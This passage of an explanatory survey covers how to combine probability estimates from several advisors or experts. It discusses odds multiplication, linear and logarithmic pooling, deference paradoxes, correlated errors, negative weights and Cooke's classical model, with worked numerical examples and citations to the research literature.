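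Multiplying the odds can produce a probability higher than either report, which Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. This is reasonable when the reports rest on separate evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, give the example of someone whose polling data make her 70% confident that a party will win a majority, and who then meets an equally rational person who is 80% confident. She should adopt the 80% if the other person has seen her data and more, but go above 80% if the other person's data are entirely separate. In the second case, multiplying the odds gives about 90%, assuming both started at even odds.

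If the advisors started from some other probability, the decision-maker has to divide out the prior odds once, because both reports already include them. Schwarz, in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, mentions two investigators who have looked at different evidence about a crime and are each 80% sure that Jones did it. Suppose there were initially five equally likely suspects, so the odds that Jones did it were 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each investigator's evidence has then multiplied the odds by 16. Together, the two sets of evidence bring the odds to 0.25 × 16 × 16 = 64, a probability of 98.5%. Multiplying the two reported odds without dividing out the prior would give only 94%.

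The starting point can also change what a report means. If the advisors who say 90% and 60% both started at 60%, the second has learned nothing either way, and the combined probability is 90%. If both started at 80%, the second has found evidence against, and the combined probability is 77%.

Multiplying the advisors' odds is clearly wrong when they have the same evidence. If two doctors read the same scan and both say 90%, multiplying would make the patient 99% sure, while linear and logarithmic pooling both leave the answer at 90%. Logarithmic pooling also gives the same result whether new evidence that everyone can see is applied before or after pooling. Suppose two advisors say 90% and 60%, and then evidence arrives that is four times as likely if the answer is no. Linear pooling gives 48% if each advisor updates before the decision-maker averages their probabilities, but 43% if the decision-maker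 averages first and then updates. Logarithmic pooling gives 48% in either order.

Inverse-variance weights can also be used in logarithmic pooling. If two advisors misjudge the same evidence by random amounts on the log-odds scale, and the first's errors are half as large as the second's, their weights should be 0.8 and 0.2. If the first then reports 90% and the second 60%, the pooled probability is 86%.

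Linear pooling fits cases like the restaurant bill. If each advisor is equally likely to be the one with the correct probability, and the other has nothing to add, the answer is the average of 90% and 60%, which is 75%. Linear pooling can also be roughly right for advisors with separate evidence, if they are estimating how often something happens. Suppose two people each toss the same coin eight times, having started with no idea of its bias. One sees eight heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 90%. The other sees five and puts it at 60%. Together they have seen 13 heads in 16 tosses, which gives 78% by the same calculation. Pettigrew and Weisberg give a formula for such cases, and it approaches the simple average as the number of tosses grows. Multiplying would be a mistake here, because both samples bear on the next toss only through the coin's bias. Even someone who knew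 the bias exactly might give heads only a 75% chance.

A listener can't always tell whether advisors share their evidence. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two people who can tell male chicks from female ones but can't explain how. Both look at the same chick, and one is 70% sure that it is male while the other is 90% sure. They may have responded to different features of the chick. If they did, the combined probability could be about 95%, from multiplying. If they responded to the same features, it could be about 82%, from logarithmic pooling. In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson (2024) works through three cases of deferring to two experts and similarly finds that the answer depends on what the listener believes about how the experts are related.

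Another argument for multiplying is that the order of consultation usually shouldn't matter. Someone who starts at 50% and averages their current opinion with each new report will end at 65% after hearing 90% and then 60%, but at 72.5% after hearing them in the reverse order. Multiplying gives 93% both times. On a single question, averaging all the opinions at the end would also remove the effect of order. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, consider the harder case of reports on different but related questions, such as newspaper columns about two election races. After each column, the reader revises the probability for that race and then adjusts every related belief to fit.

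Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules that treat the two opinions alike and meet three further conditions, only multiplying guarantees the same final beliefs in either order. One of the three conditions is that two opinions of 50% should combine to 50%. For a reader at 40% and a columnist at 80%, multiplying gives 73% and averaging gives 60%. The argument covers only cases in which order ought not to matter. As an example of a case where it does matter, they mention a pundit who gives a serious opinion if asked first, but is so insulted at being asked second that they say something wild.

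### Deferring to two experts

It seems natural to believe a good forecaster who says 30%, and to settle somewhere in between if a second good forecaster says something else. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proves that nobody can consistently plan to do both. Suppose that Al and Bert forecast rain, and that you want to meet four conditions:

1. You aren't certain that Al and Bert will give the same forecast.
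2. If you learn only that Al's forecast is a, your probability of rain is a.
3. If you learn only that Bert's forecast is b, your probability of rain is b.
4. If you learn both, your probability is a weighted average of a and b, with fixed positive weights.

In Gallow's example, a friend has seen the forecasts and remembers that both forecasters gave a figure of 1/3, but not whether each figure was for rain or for dry weather. Each forecaster's probability of rain was therefore 1/3 or 2/3. Suppose you learn that Al's was 1/3. If Bert's was also 1/3, the average is 1/3, and if Bert's was 2/3, the average is higher. Before you learn Bert's, your probability must be the mean of these two results, weighted by how likely each is. It can equal 1/3, as deferring to Al requires, only if you are certain that Bert agrees.

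A similar argument works for any finite set of possible forecasts. Suppose Al gives the lowest forecast that either might give. Bert's can't be lower, so any chance that it is higher would raise your probability above Al's. You must therefore be certain that Bert will match it. Likewise, if Bert gives the lowest forecast, Al must match it. You can then set that value aside and repeat the argument with the next lowest, continuing until you have shown that you must be certain they will agree on every forecast.

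Gallow's general proof uses averages. Conditions 2 to 4 imply that, whatever Al says, you must expect Bert to say the same on average, and the other way round. Writing A and B for the two forecasts and E for the expected value, it follows that E[AB] equals both E[A²] and E[B²]. Hence

E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] − 2E[AB] + E[B²] = 0

and the forecasts can never differ. According to Pettigrew and Weisberg, Dawid and colleagues had already proved this in 1995.

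The result doesn't depend on the kind of average. *How to serve two epistemic masters* (Wroński and Gyenis, 2024) extends it to every rule that gives an answer strictly between two forecasts when they differ and returns the shared forecast when they agree, as long as the number of possible forecasts is finite. For yes-or-no questions, these rules include logarithmic pooling. *A Trilemma about Deference, Judgment Aggregation and Disagreement* extends the result to any finite number of experts.

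Gallow would give up either condition 2 or condition 3, and suggests two ways to do so. The first is to defer to neither forecaster when you have heard only one of them. In the example, your probability might be 1/2 if the forecasts differ and 5/12 if you have heard only that Al's forecast is 1/3. This is sensible if each forecast contains some random error, because you should then move only part of the way towards a single forecast. The second is to rank the experts and follow Al whenever they disagree. You can then defer to Al but not to Bert. In Gallow's version of this case, your probability would stay at 1/2 if you heard only Bert's forecast.

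Schwarz replies that you can defer to both experts, in his case the objective chance of rain and your own future opinion, if you settle different disagreements between them in different ways. Suppose the chance is 80%. You should adopt your future opinion if you will have seen rain by tomorrow, and the chance if you won't have looked outside. If you will have seen only fog, you might choose a probability in between. Schwarz shows that these answers can average exactly 80%, so that you defer to the chance while still deferring to your future opinion.

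This flexibility can't help with Al and Bert when each forecast is either 1/3 or 2/3. If you believe their shared figure whenever they agree, deferring to either one requires you to adopt his forecast whenever they differ, so you can't defer to both. Gallow concludes that changing the weights won't solve the problem, and finds it implausible to believe anything other than 1/3 when both say 1/3.

It is quite plausible, however, if they have separate evidence. Multiplying the odds gives a probability of 1/5 when both say 1/3, and 1/2 when they differ. If Al says 1/3 and the forecasters' evidence is independent given the weather, Bert agrees with probability 5/9. Your probability before you hear from Bert is therefore 5/9 × 1/5 + 4/9 × 1/2, which is 1/3. So you can defer to Al alone, and by the same calculation to Bert alone, while expecting them to disagree quite often. Pettigrew and Weisberg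 prove that this works generally if you and both experts start from the same prior, the experts' evidence is independent given the truth, and you divide out the prior once. Al and Bert don't quite fit these conditions, because in Gallow's story they discuss their forecasts before finalizing them.

Wroński and Gyenis object that multiplying sometimes prevents you from deferring to an expert you could otherwise follow. Suppose one expert always says 70% or 80%, and the other always says 60% or 90%. If the first says 80%, multiplying the odds gives more than 80% whatever the second says, so you can't believe 80% after hearing the first alone. But the example uses the simple formula, which assumes everyone started at even odds. Someone who defers to the first expert must start between 70% and 80%. If everyone started at 75% and the first expert says 80%, dividing out the starting odds gives a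 combined probability of 67% or 92%, depending on the second expert, and you can again defer to both.

For experts who seldom disagree, a small departure from full deference may be enough. In one of Wroński and Gyenis's examples, the two experts differ 4% of the time, and the listener takes a simple average when they do. The listener can then defer completely to one expert and come within 0.2 percentage points of full deference to the other. The departure is larger when the experts' forecasts are further apart. If one says 20% or 80% and the other says 40% or 60%, the listener in their example defers completely to the second but departs from full deference to the first by 13 percentage points.

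## Advisors who share information or make the same mistakes

In the running example, an expert who is right 90% of the time says yes, and three colleagues who are each right 70% of the time say no. If all four err independently, the decision-maker should side with the colleagues. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the colleagues all copied their answer from the same memo, which is also right 70% of the time. Each colleague is still right 70% of the time, but the chance that all three are wrong rises from 2.7% to 4.1%. Their agreement now multiplies the odds of no by 8.9 instead of 12.7. The expert's answer divides those odds by 9, so the decision-maker should now choose yes.

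### Why advisors err together

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, describe a patient who hears the same diagnosis from two doctors. The doctors may have used the same test results, talked to each other, or had similar training. A correlation between their past diagnoses doesn't show which of these caused it. The cause matters to the patient because a new test would help if the old one was faulty, but might not if both doctors learned to misread such tests.

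Advisors can also reach similar opinions from different facts. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu model how closely two judges' opinions agree, and find that the correlation between the cues the judges use is central. For example, one analyst may study a company's sales and another its profits, but in a good year both figures are high and both analysts are optimistic.

In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) measured how strong this correlation is in practice, using records from expert panels that had answered some questions with known answers. They noted whether each expert's middle estimate was too high or too low on each question, and correlated these results between experts. In a panel of eight experts on how released material disperses, the average correlation was 0.55. All eight were too low on 8 of the 23 questions. If experts with the same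 individual records had erred independently, this would be expected on fewer than one question. Among five investment managers who forecast office rents, the average correlation was 0.32.

Kallen and Cooke's statistical test rejected independence in only about half of the panels, which they thought was weaker evidence of dependence than many people would expect. However, the test may have had too little data. It rejected independence in 11 of the 12 panels with at least 15 test questions, but in only one of the 14 with fewer.

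### The limit on what more advisors can add

Suppose each advisor's error is the sum of a part shared by all the advisors and a part unique to that advisor. Averaging their estimates reduces the individual parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. The shared part may push estimates too high on one question and too low on the next, so the decision-maker can't learn its size and subtract it, as they could with a constant bias.

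If k advisors each have error variance σ², and every pair has error correlation r, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (k−1)r) / k

The average of n independent advisors would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisors that the k correlated ones are worth:

n = k / (1 + (k−1)r)

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) consider equally good advisors whose errors follow a joint bell curve, with correlation r between any two advisors' errors. When r is positive, the advisors are together worth no more than 1/r independent advisors (n never exceeds 1/r), however many the decision-maker consults. They call such upper bounds "remarkably low".

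| Error correlation | 2 advisors are worth | 4 are worth | 10 are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

For example, if ten house appraisers each have a typical error of $10,000 and err independently, the typical error of their average is $3,160. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is $7,420, and adding more appraisers could not bring it below $7,070. If the eight dispersion experts were equally good and the sizes of their errors had a correlation of 0.55, together they would be as informative as about 1.6 independent experts. The number may be even lower, because two experts' errors usually correlate more strongly in size than a record of "too high" and "too low" shows.

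A similar limit applies to yes-or-no answers. In an example from Pilditch and colleagues, two friends tell you there will be a storm tomorrow. Before hearing from them, you thought a storm was as likely as not. Each friend relies on a weather report that is right 80% of the time, and passes it on correctly 80% of the time. After hearing one friend, you should be 68% sure of a storm. Hearing the other should make you 82% sure if they relied on separate reports, but only 76% sure if they relied on the same one. More friends who had heard the same report could make you surer of what it said, but never more than 80% sure of a storm.

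A weaker advisor whose errors are independent can therefore be more useful than a better one who tends to make the same mistakes as your current advisor. Suppose your appraiser has a typical error of $5,000. Adding an equally accurate appraiser whose errors have a 0.8 correlation with the first's would reduce the typical error to $4,740. Adding an independent appraiser with a typical error of $10,000 instead would reduce it to $4,470, as in the earlier example. The difference matters more when each appraiser charges a fee.

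### Negative weights

The inverse-variance weights for independent advisors need a correction when their errors are correlated. For two advisors with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the best weight for the first is

w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

and the other gets 1−w. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, take this formula from a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger and examine what happens when w is negative. This occurs when the correlation exceeds σ₂/σ₁, the better advisor's typical error divided by the weaker one's.

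Suppose the better appraiser has a typical error of $5,000 and says $300,000, while the weaker one has a typical error of $10,000 and says $310,000. If the correlation between their errors is above 0.5, the weaker appraiser's weight is negative.

| Error correlation | Weaker appraiser's best weight | Combined estimate | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | $302,000 | $4,470 |
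| 0.3 | 0.11 | $301,100 | $4,890 |
| 0.5 | 0 | $300,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | $296,700 | $4,470 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | $294,300 | $3,680 |

A higher estimate from the weaker appraiser lowers the answer here because it suggests that both estimates are too high. This is easiest to see when the correlation is 1, so that the weaker appraiser always errs in the same direction as the better one and by twice as much. If the weaker estimate is $10,000 higher, the better one must be $10,000 too high and the weaker one $20,000 too high, so the house is worth $290,000. With a correlation of 0.8, the gap between the estimates still suggests that both are too high, but with less certainty.

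At a correlation of exactly 0.5, the weaker appraiser is no use. This is the correlation you would get if the weaker appraiser copied the better one's estimate and added random noise. As the correlation rises above 0.5, the weaker appraiser becomes useful again, and at 0.8 helps as much as an independent appraiser of the same quality would.

Forecasters rarely use negative weights and usually set them to zero, mainly because they have to estimate the correlation and the typical errors from past forecasts, and small mistakes can change the weights a great deal. Suppose two advisors have typical errors of 5 and 5.5 and a correlation of 0.95. The better one should get a weight of 1.375 and the other −0.375. If a short record made the worse advisor look slightly better than the other, the decision-maker might swap the two weights.

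Setting negative weights to zero makes the weights more stable, but Radchenko and colleagues argue that zero is an arbitrary cutoff. They tried other cutoffs on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Allowing slightly negative weights often improved the forecasts by more than 10% over a cutoff of zero. The best cutoff improved on equal weighting by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment.

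Modeling the correlation doesn't always help, though. Kallen and Cooke tried a method that treats every pair of experts as equally correlated. On the dispersion panel, it scored 0.0001 for calibration, where higher is better, while equal weighting scored 0.15. On the office rents, the two methods had about the same overall score.

### When dependence helps

Philosophers of science have long held that varied evidence supports a claim more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal. *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes 2021) reviews models in which this is false. In the best-known model, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, and the listener doesn't know which.

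Suppose a laboratory has a 20% chance of being reliable, and otherwise says yes at random 20% of the time. The claim it is testing has a 50% chance of being true. If the same laboratory runs two separate tests and says yes both times, the probability of the claim should rise to 88%. If two such laboratories each run one test and both say yes, it should rise to only 84%. A laboratory that answers at random would seldom say yes twice, so the repeated answer is a sign that the laboratory is reliable.

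More generally, let ρ be the chance that a source is reliable and a the chance that an unreliable one says yes. Two positive answers from one source multiply the odds of the claim by 1 + x/a², where x = ρ/(1−ρ). One positive answer from each of two sources multiplies them by (1 + x/a)². The single source is better only if x + 2a is less than 1, which requires that a source is more likely to be unreliable than reliable and that an unreliable source says yes less than half the time. If each laboratory had a 50% chance of being reliable, the claim would be 97% likely after positive answers from two laboratories and 96% likely after two from the same one.

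The result also depends on how unreliable sources go wrong. The philosopher François Claveau assumed that they are stuck on one answer, like a broken gauge. Asking a stuck source again reveals nothing new, so in this model two independent sources are always better than one. However, Claveau found cases in which making two partly dependent sources somewhat more independent weakened the support they gave. Landes shows that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent and that these cases disappear under a simpler measure, though Bovens and Hartmann's cases remain. So asking the same advisor again may be sensible if you suspect they are guessing, but not if you suspect they always give the same answer.

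Dependence can also help when one advisor has read another's report. In *Integrating dependent evidence*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018) imagine two experts, Bailey and Campbell, investigating whether sabotage caused a plane crash. Before they investigate, the chance of sabotage is 50%. Each expert working alone is wrong 20% of the time. If Bailey reads Campbell's report first, her error rate falls to 10% when Campbell is right but rises to 40% when Campbell is wrong.

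| Reports heard | Probability of sabotage if Bailey worked alone | Probability if she read Campbell's report |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey says sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Both say sabotage | 94% | 90% |
| Bailey says sabotage, Campbell says no | 50% | 60% |

If both say sabotage, Bailey may have repeated Campbell's mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be. If they disagree, Bailey has rejected Campbell's conclusion after reading it. She would do this 60% of the time if Campbell is wrong but only 10% of the time if Campbell is right. Campbell has a 20% chance of being wrong and an 80% chance of being right, so the odds are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 3 to 2, in Bailey's favor. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) prove mathematically in *Dependencies in evidential reports* that dependence can be an advantage when the reports conflict or only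 one has arrived.

The example depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If Bailey's error rate stayed at 20% when Campbell's report was right but still rose to 40% when the report was wrong, reading it would make her less reliable. If the two then disagreed, the probability of sabotage would be 43%, compared with 50% if she had worked alone. Reading a colleague's report helps only if the reader can recognize mistakes in it, or learns enough from it to make up for the mistakes they copy.

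All these calculations also require the listener to know who relied on whom. Pilditch and colleagues show in *The problem of dependency* how quickly this becomes difficult. Suppose you hear about the storm only from Danny, who has heard from both friends. If the friends used the same weather report, Danny's opinion should count for less, but how much less depends on whether he has already allowed for that. The usual probability models can't tell you this, because they take Danny's reliability as an input.

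### Whether people notice dependence

Budescu and Yu (2007), in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, ran three studies of how people combine probabilities from several advisors. They varied how well the advisors' cues predicted the event and how strongly the cues were correlated. The correlation did not affect participants' confidence, although a higher correlation should have lowered it. Their confidence depended mainly on how predictable the event seemed, how much the advisors agreed, and how confident the advisors said they were. Budescu and Yu attributed this to "system neglect", a tendency to react to the opinions and overlook the process that produced them.

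Relying on agreement is risky because advisors who share information tend to agree more. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) found that people made more accurate judgments from independent opinions but were more confident in judgments based on dependent ones.

In *Shared Evidence* (2019), Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado asked 196 people to judge whether a patient had a disease, starting from a probability of 50%. Lab technicians reported whether cell samples contained a biomarker. The biomarker was present in 90% of samples from people with the disease and 10% of samples from others, and each technician was right about a sample 80% of the time. For some participants, the second technician examined the same sample as the first, and for others a different one. This made no difference to the participants' estimates.

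By Bayes' rule, two positive reports should have raised the probability to 89% with different samples and 85% with the same one. A difference of four percentage points is easy to miss, so the mistake was not large. Participants also changed their estimates too little in response to reports generally. When they could choose which sample the second technician should examine, 51% wanted a different one, but 36% preferred the same one, which would tell them less.

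The plane crash study tested whether people understand that dependence can sometimes help. Its 200 participants first estimated how Campbell's report would affect Bailey's error rate. On average, they thought a correct report would leave it almost unchanged, at 21%, and a wrong one would raise it to 38%. The researchers then used each person's estimates to work out whether Bailey's report was better evidence if she had read Campbell's. When both experts said sabotage, 46% of participants gave the answer their own estimates implied. When the experts disagreed, only 36% did, about the rate expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Participants tended to prefer independent reports even when their own estimates favored dependent ones.

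In other experiments, people were more sensitive to shared information. In *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, adults could clearly see whether informants had shared their evidence, and the adults' judgments came close to those of a Bayesian model. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* reports that an independent consensus persuaded people only slightly more than a dependent one.

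People may notice dependence without adjusting their beliefs for it. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, gave 80 people a medical case and a criminal case. In one of the two, the second investigator had read the first one's report. Participants rated how far the second report depended on the first, from 0 to 100, and the average was 46 if the investigator had read the first report and 11 if not. But whether the investigator had read it made no significant difference to how likely participants thought the tumor or the suspect's guilt was. People who saw more dependence changed their estimates less after the second report, but perceived dependence explained only about 4% of the variation.

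Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, found a similar gap among 465 people judging whether a warehouse fire was arson. Most participants preferred to hear from an investigator who had not seen the first report, except when the other investigators came from different companies and used different evidence. But when they read the reports, the independent one changed their beliefs no more than the dependent one. The design may partly explain this, since everyone read both reports and had to imagine having seen only one.

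*Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019) shows that people who ignore correlation always overvalue correlated information if that is their only mistake, but may not if they also overestimate how precise information is. People who are bad at discounting overlapping opinions may still do fairly well if they can choose their advisors, because most would rather ask someone independent.

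## Track records or equal weights when reliability is uncertain

A decision-maker needs long track records to estimate advisors' accuracies well enough to weigh their advice. Suppose one advisor is right 80% of the time and another 70%. With about 140 scored yes-or-no answers from each, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the difference only half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 290 answers each. With ten answers each, the weaker advisor gets the higher score 22% of the time and ties 18% of the time.

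Short records can also produce absurd weights. The 80% advisor has an 11% chance of getting ten out of ten questions right, and an accuracy of 100% gives the advisor an infinite log-odds weight. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record. The estimated accuracy is then 11/12 and the weight is 2.4, still far above the correct 1.39.

### When a simple average is good enough

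Equal weighting needs no record at all. If two advisors make independent, unbiased estimates with error variances σ₁² and σ₂², the variance of their simple average is (σ₁² + σ₂²)/4. This is smaller than σ₁² whenever

σ₂² < 3σ₁²

This is the earlier condition that the weaker advisor's typical error must be less than about 1.73 times the better one's. Two appraisers with typical errors of $5,000 and $8,000 meet this condition, because the larger error is 1.6 times the smaller, and their average has a typical error of $4,720. The appraisers in the earlier example, with typical errors of $5,000 and $10,000, don't meet it, but a client has to know which appraiser is weaker before ignoring that one's estimate.

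The threshold rises with the number of advisors. If one of k independent advisors is the best and the rest are tied, the average of all k beats the best one as long as the others' error variance is less than k + 1 times the best one's. With ten advisors, the others' typical errors can be up to about 3.3 times the best one's. Shared errors lower the threshold. If two advisors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weaker one's typical error can be only about 1.3 times the better one's, so averaging the appraisers with errors of $5,000 and $8,000 would no longer beat using the better one alone.

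Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, mainly because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is so hard to construct. Simple averages have a weakness too. The variance formulas assume that enormous errors are very rare, but according to *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, experts' single-figure forecasts contain them so often that an average may not stabilize as more experts are added, whatever their weights. The median also gives every advisor equal weight, but one wild estimate hardly moves it.

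### How wrong the weights can be

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, examine a decision-maker who weighs one advisor's estimate against his or her own but misjudges which of them is better, or by how much. The same mathematics applies to two advisors. If w* is the best weight for the better advisor and w is the weight the decision-maker actually uses, the variance of the combined error is

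smallest possible variance + (σ₁² + σ₂²)(w − w*)²

Equal weighting means w = 0.5, so any other w beats it if it is closer to the best weight than 0.5 is. The table shows how far w can be from the best weight and still beat equal weighting when the better appraiser's typical error is $5,000. The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that the client estimates each appraiser's error variance from ten past valuations.

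| Weaker appraiser's typical error | Typical error of simple average | Typical error with best weights | Better appraiser's best weight | Weights that beat averaging | Chance that estimated weights do worse than averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,500 | $3,720 | $3,700 | 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 77% |
| $6,500 | $4,100 | $3,960 | 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.76 | 39% |
| $8,000 | $4,720 | $4,240 | 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.94 | 8% |
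| $10,000 | $5,590 | $4,470 | 0.80 | 0.50 to 1 | 2% |

When the appraisers are almost equally good, perfect weights would save only $20, and a short record will probably mislead the client. When one is clearly better, the client can benefit from weighting even with a rough estimate of how much better. With errors of $5,000 and $8,000, the true ratio is 1.6, but weights based on any estimate between 1 and 3.9 would still give a more accurate result than weighting the appraisers equally.

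A cautious client can use weights halfway between equal weights and the estimated ones. If the estimates are right, this achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in variance, because the extra variance depends on the square of the distance from the best weight. It also cuts the effect of estimation errors on the variance to a quarter. For the third pair in the table, the halfway weight is 0.61 and the typical error is $4,360.

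Choosing one advisor and ignoring the other is much riskier. Bednarik and Schultze find that choosing beats imperfect weighting only when the gap in ability is large and the decision-maker notices but severely underestimates it. They also consider a decision-maker who averages the two opinions unless one person's error variance seems at least three times the other's, and then follows the better one. Weighting usually beats this rule too, because anyone who exaggerates the gap will sometimes follow a single advisor when the real gap is too small to justify it.

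Their model covers two unbiased people, so the decision-maker has to estimate only one ratio. With many advisors, the decision-maker can get many more weights wrong, and Bednarik and Schultze note that unequal weights then usually do worse than a simple average.

A compromise for larger groups is to average the judgments of only a few of the best performers. Bednarik and Schultze cite two studies from 2014 in which this beat averaging everyone's judgments. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, point to the Good Judgment Project, which used track records to select a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people and won a US intelligence forecasting tournament.

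Averaging a small group's opinions limits the harm from picking a weak advisor. Suppose five appraisers have typical errors of $5,000 and five have typical errors of $10,000, with all errors independent. The average of the best five has a typical error of $2,240. Replacing one of them with a weak appraiser raises this to $2,830, whereas a client who relies on a single appraiser and picks a weak one faces a typical error of $10,000 instead of $5,000. But the average of all ten has a typical error of $2,500, so selecting five is worse than including everyone if even one of the five is weak.

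In *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence*, Sapir (1998) calculates how often each voting rule is best for yes-or-no questions when advisors' abilities vary at random. With three advisors, following the most accurate one is best 75% of the time and a simple majority is best 25% of the time. With five, these figures fall to 31% and 1%, and some other weighted vote is best in the remaining cases.

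The best rule may be only slightly more accurate than the next best, which would weaken this case against equal weighting. Suppose each advisor's accuracy is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50% and 100%, and they err independently. The best of three advisors is right 87.5% of the time on average, and a majority of the three is right 84.4% of the time. With nine advisors, both figures are about 95%. Someone who can't tell which advisor is best and follows one at random is right only 75% of the time.

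### How Cooke's classical model scores experts

The best-known method of performance weighting for expert panels is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it to advise on nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. The experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The test questions must come from the experts' own field. In one early study, experts' scores on almanac questions did not predict their scores on professional ones.

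For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. There should be a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how the analyst turns these figures into weights:

1. Count where the true answers fall. The three figures divide the scale into four ranges. Over many questions, a calibrated expert would have 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in them.
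2. Compare the actual shares s with these expected shares p by calculating 2M × Σ s ln(s/p), where M is the number of test questions. The expert's score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Cooke calls this score statistical accuracy.
3. Measure how narrow the expert's ranges are by calculating Σ p ln(p/r), where r is the share of the whole scale that each range covers. The average over all the questions is the information score.
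4. Multiply the two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get a weight of zero, and the others get weights in proportion to their products.
5. Average the experts' probability distributions with these weights, and score the result on the test questions as if it were another expert. Repeat this with different cutoffs and keep the one with the highest score.

The table shows three experts who have answered ten test questions, with their weights before any cutoff. Hanea and Nane calculate the information scores for estimates of a percentage with low and high figures of 30 and 70, 40 and 60, and 5 and 25.

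| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 51% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.14 | 0.44 | 49% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.21 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

Expert C's answers look the most precise, but the truth lies outside C's low and high figures on six out of ten questions. Statistical accuracy varies so much between experts that it largely determines their weights. Information matters mainly between experts with similar statistical accuracy.

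With only ten questions, small differences in statistical accuracy mean very little. Hanea and Nane construct two experts who give identical answers except for four middle figures. The expert who gets those four exactly right scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. If their information scores were equal, the formula would give the higher-scoring expert more than twice the other's weight. Hanea and Nane advise against treating such a gap in scores as a real difference, and they recommend at least 15 test questions for a typical study instead of the original eight to ten.

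### Whether performance weighting beats equal weighting

A fair comparison has to use questions that were not used to set the weights. The true answers to the questions of interest rarely become available, so researchers split the test questions instead. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, did this for 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They set the weights on 80% of each study's questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split (45 for a study with ten questions).

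Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies, and its score was typically 1.63 times that of equal weighting. Colson and Cooke had earlier found an advantage for performance weighting in 26 of 33 studies, but those 33 were part of the same collection, so they are not separate evidence.

Performance weighting had the better combined score because its ranges were narrower, but equal weighting was slightly better calibrated. On the held-out questions, average statistical accuracy was 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues consider the narrower ranges well worth the small loss in accuracy, since doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the range between the low and high figures. Someone who mainly fears being surprised by an extreme result might reasonably disagree.

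The advantage also depends on having at least one very good expert. Performance weighting typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weighting when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times as high otherwise.

The weights can be very unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from 560 different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set, and seven of them got no weight from one set and all of it from another. So the comparisons support the general method more than any particular weights. Colson and Cooke also describe a study, named San Diego, in which performance weighting did better than equal weighting on the questions that set the weights but worse on held-out questions, however many questions they used to set the weights.

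Colson and Cooke review earlier tests, which had mixed results. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, weighted the experts by their performance on the others and used those weights to forecast the missing answer. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in nine of 14 studies, which is not a significant difference. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the sample to 40.

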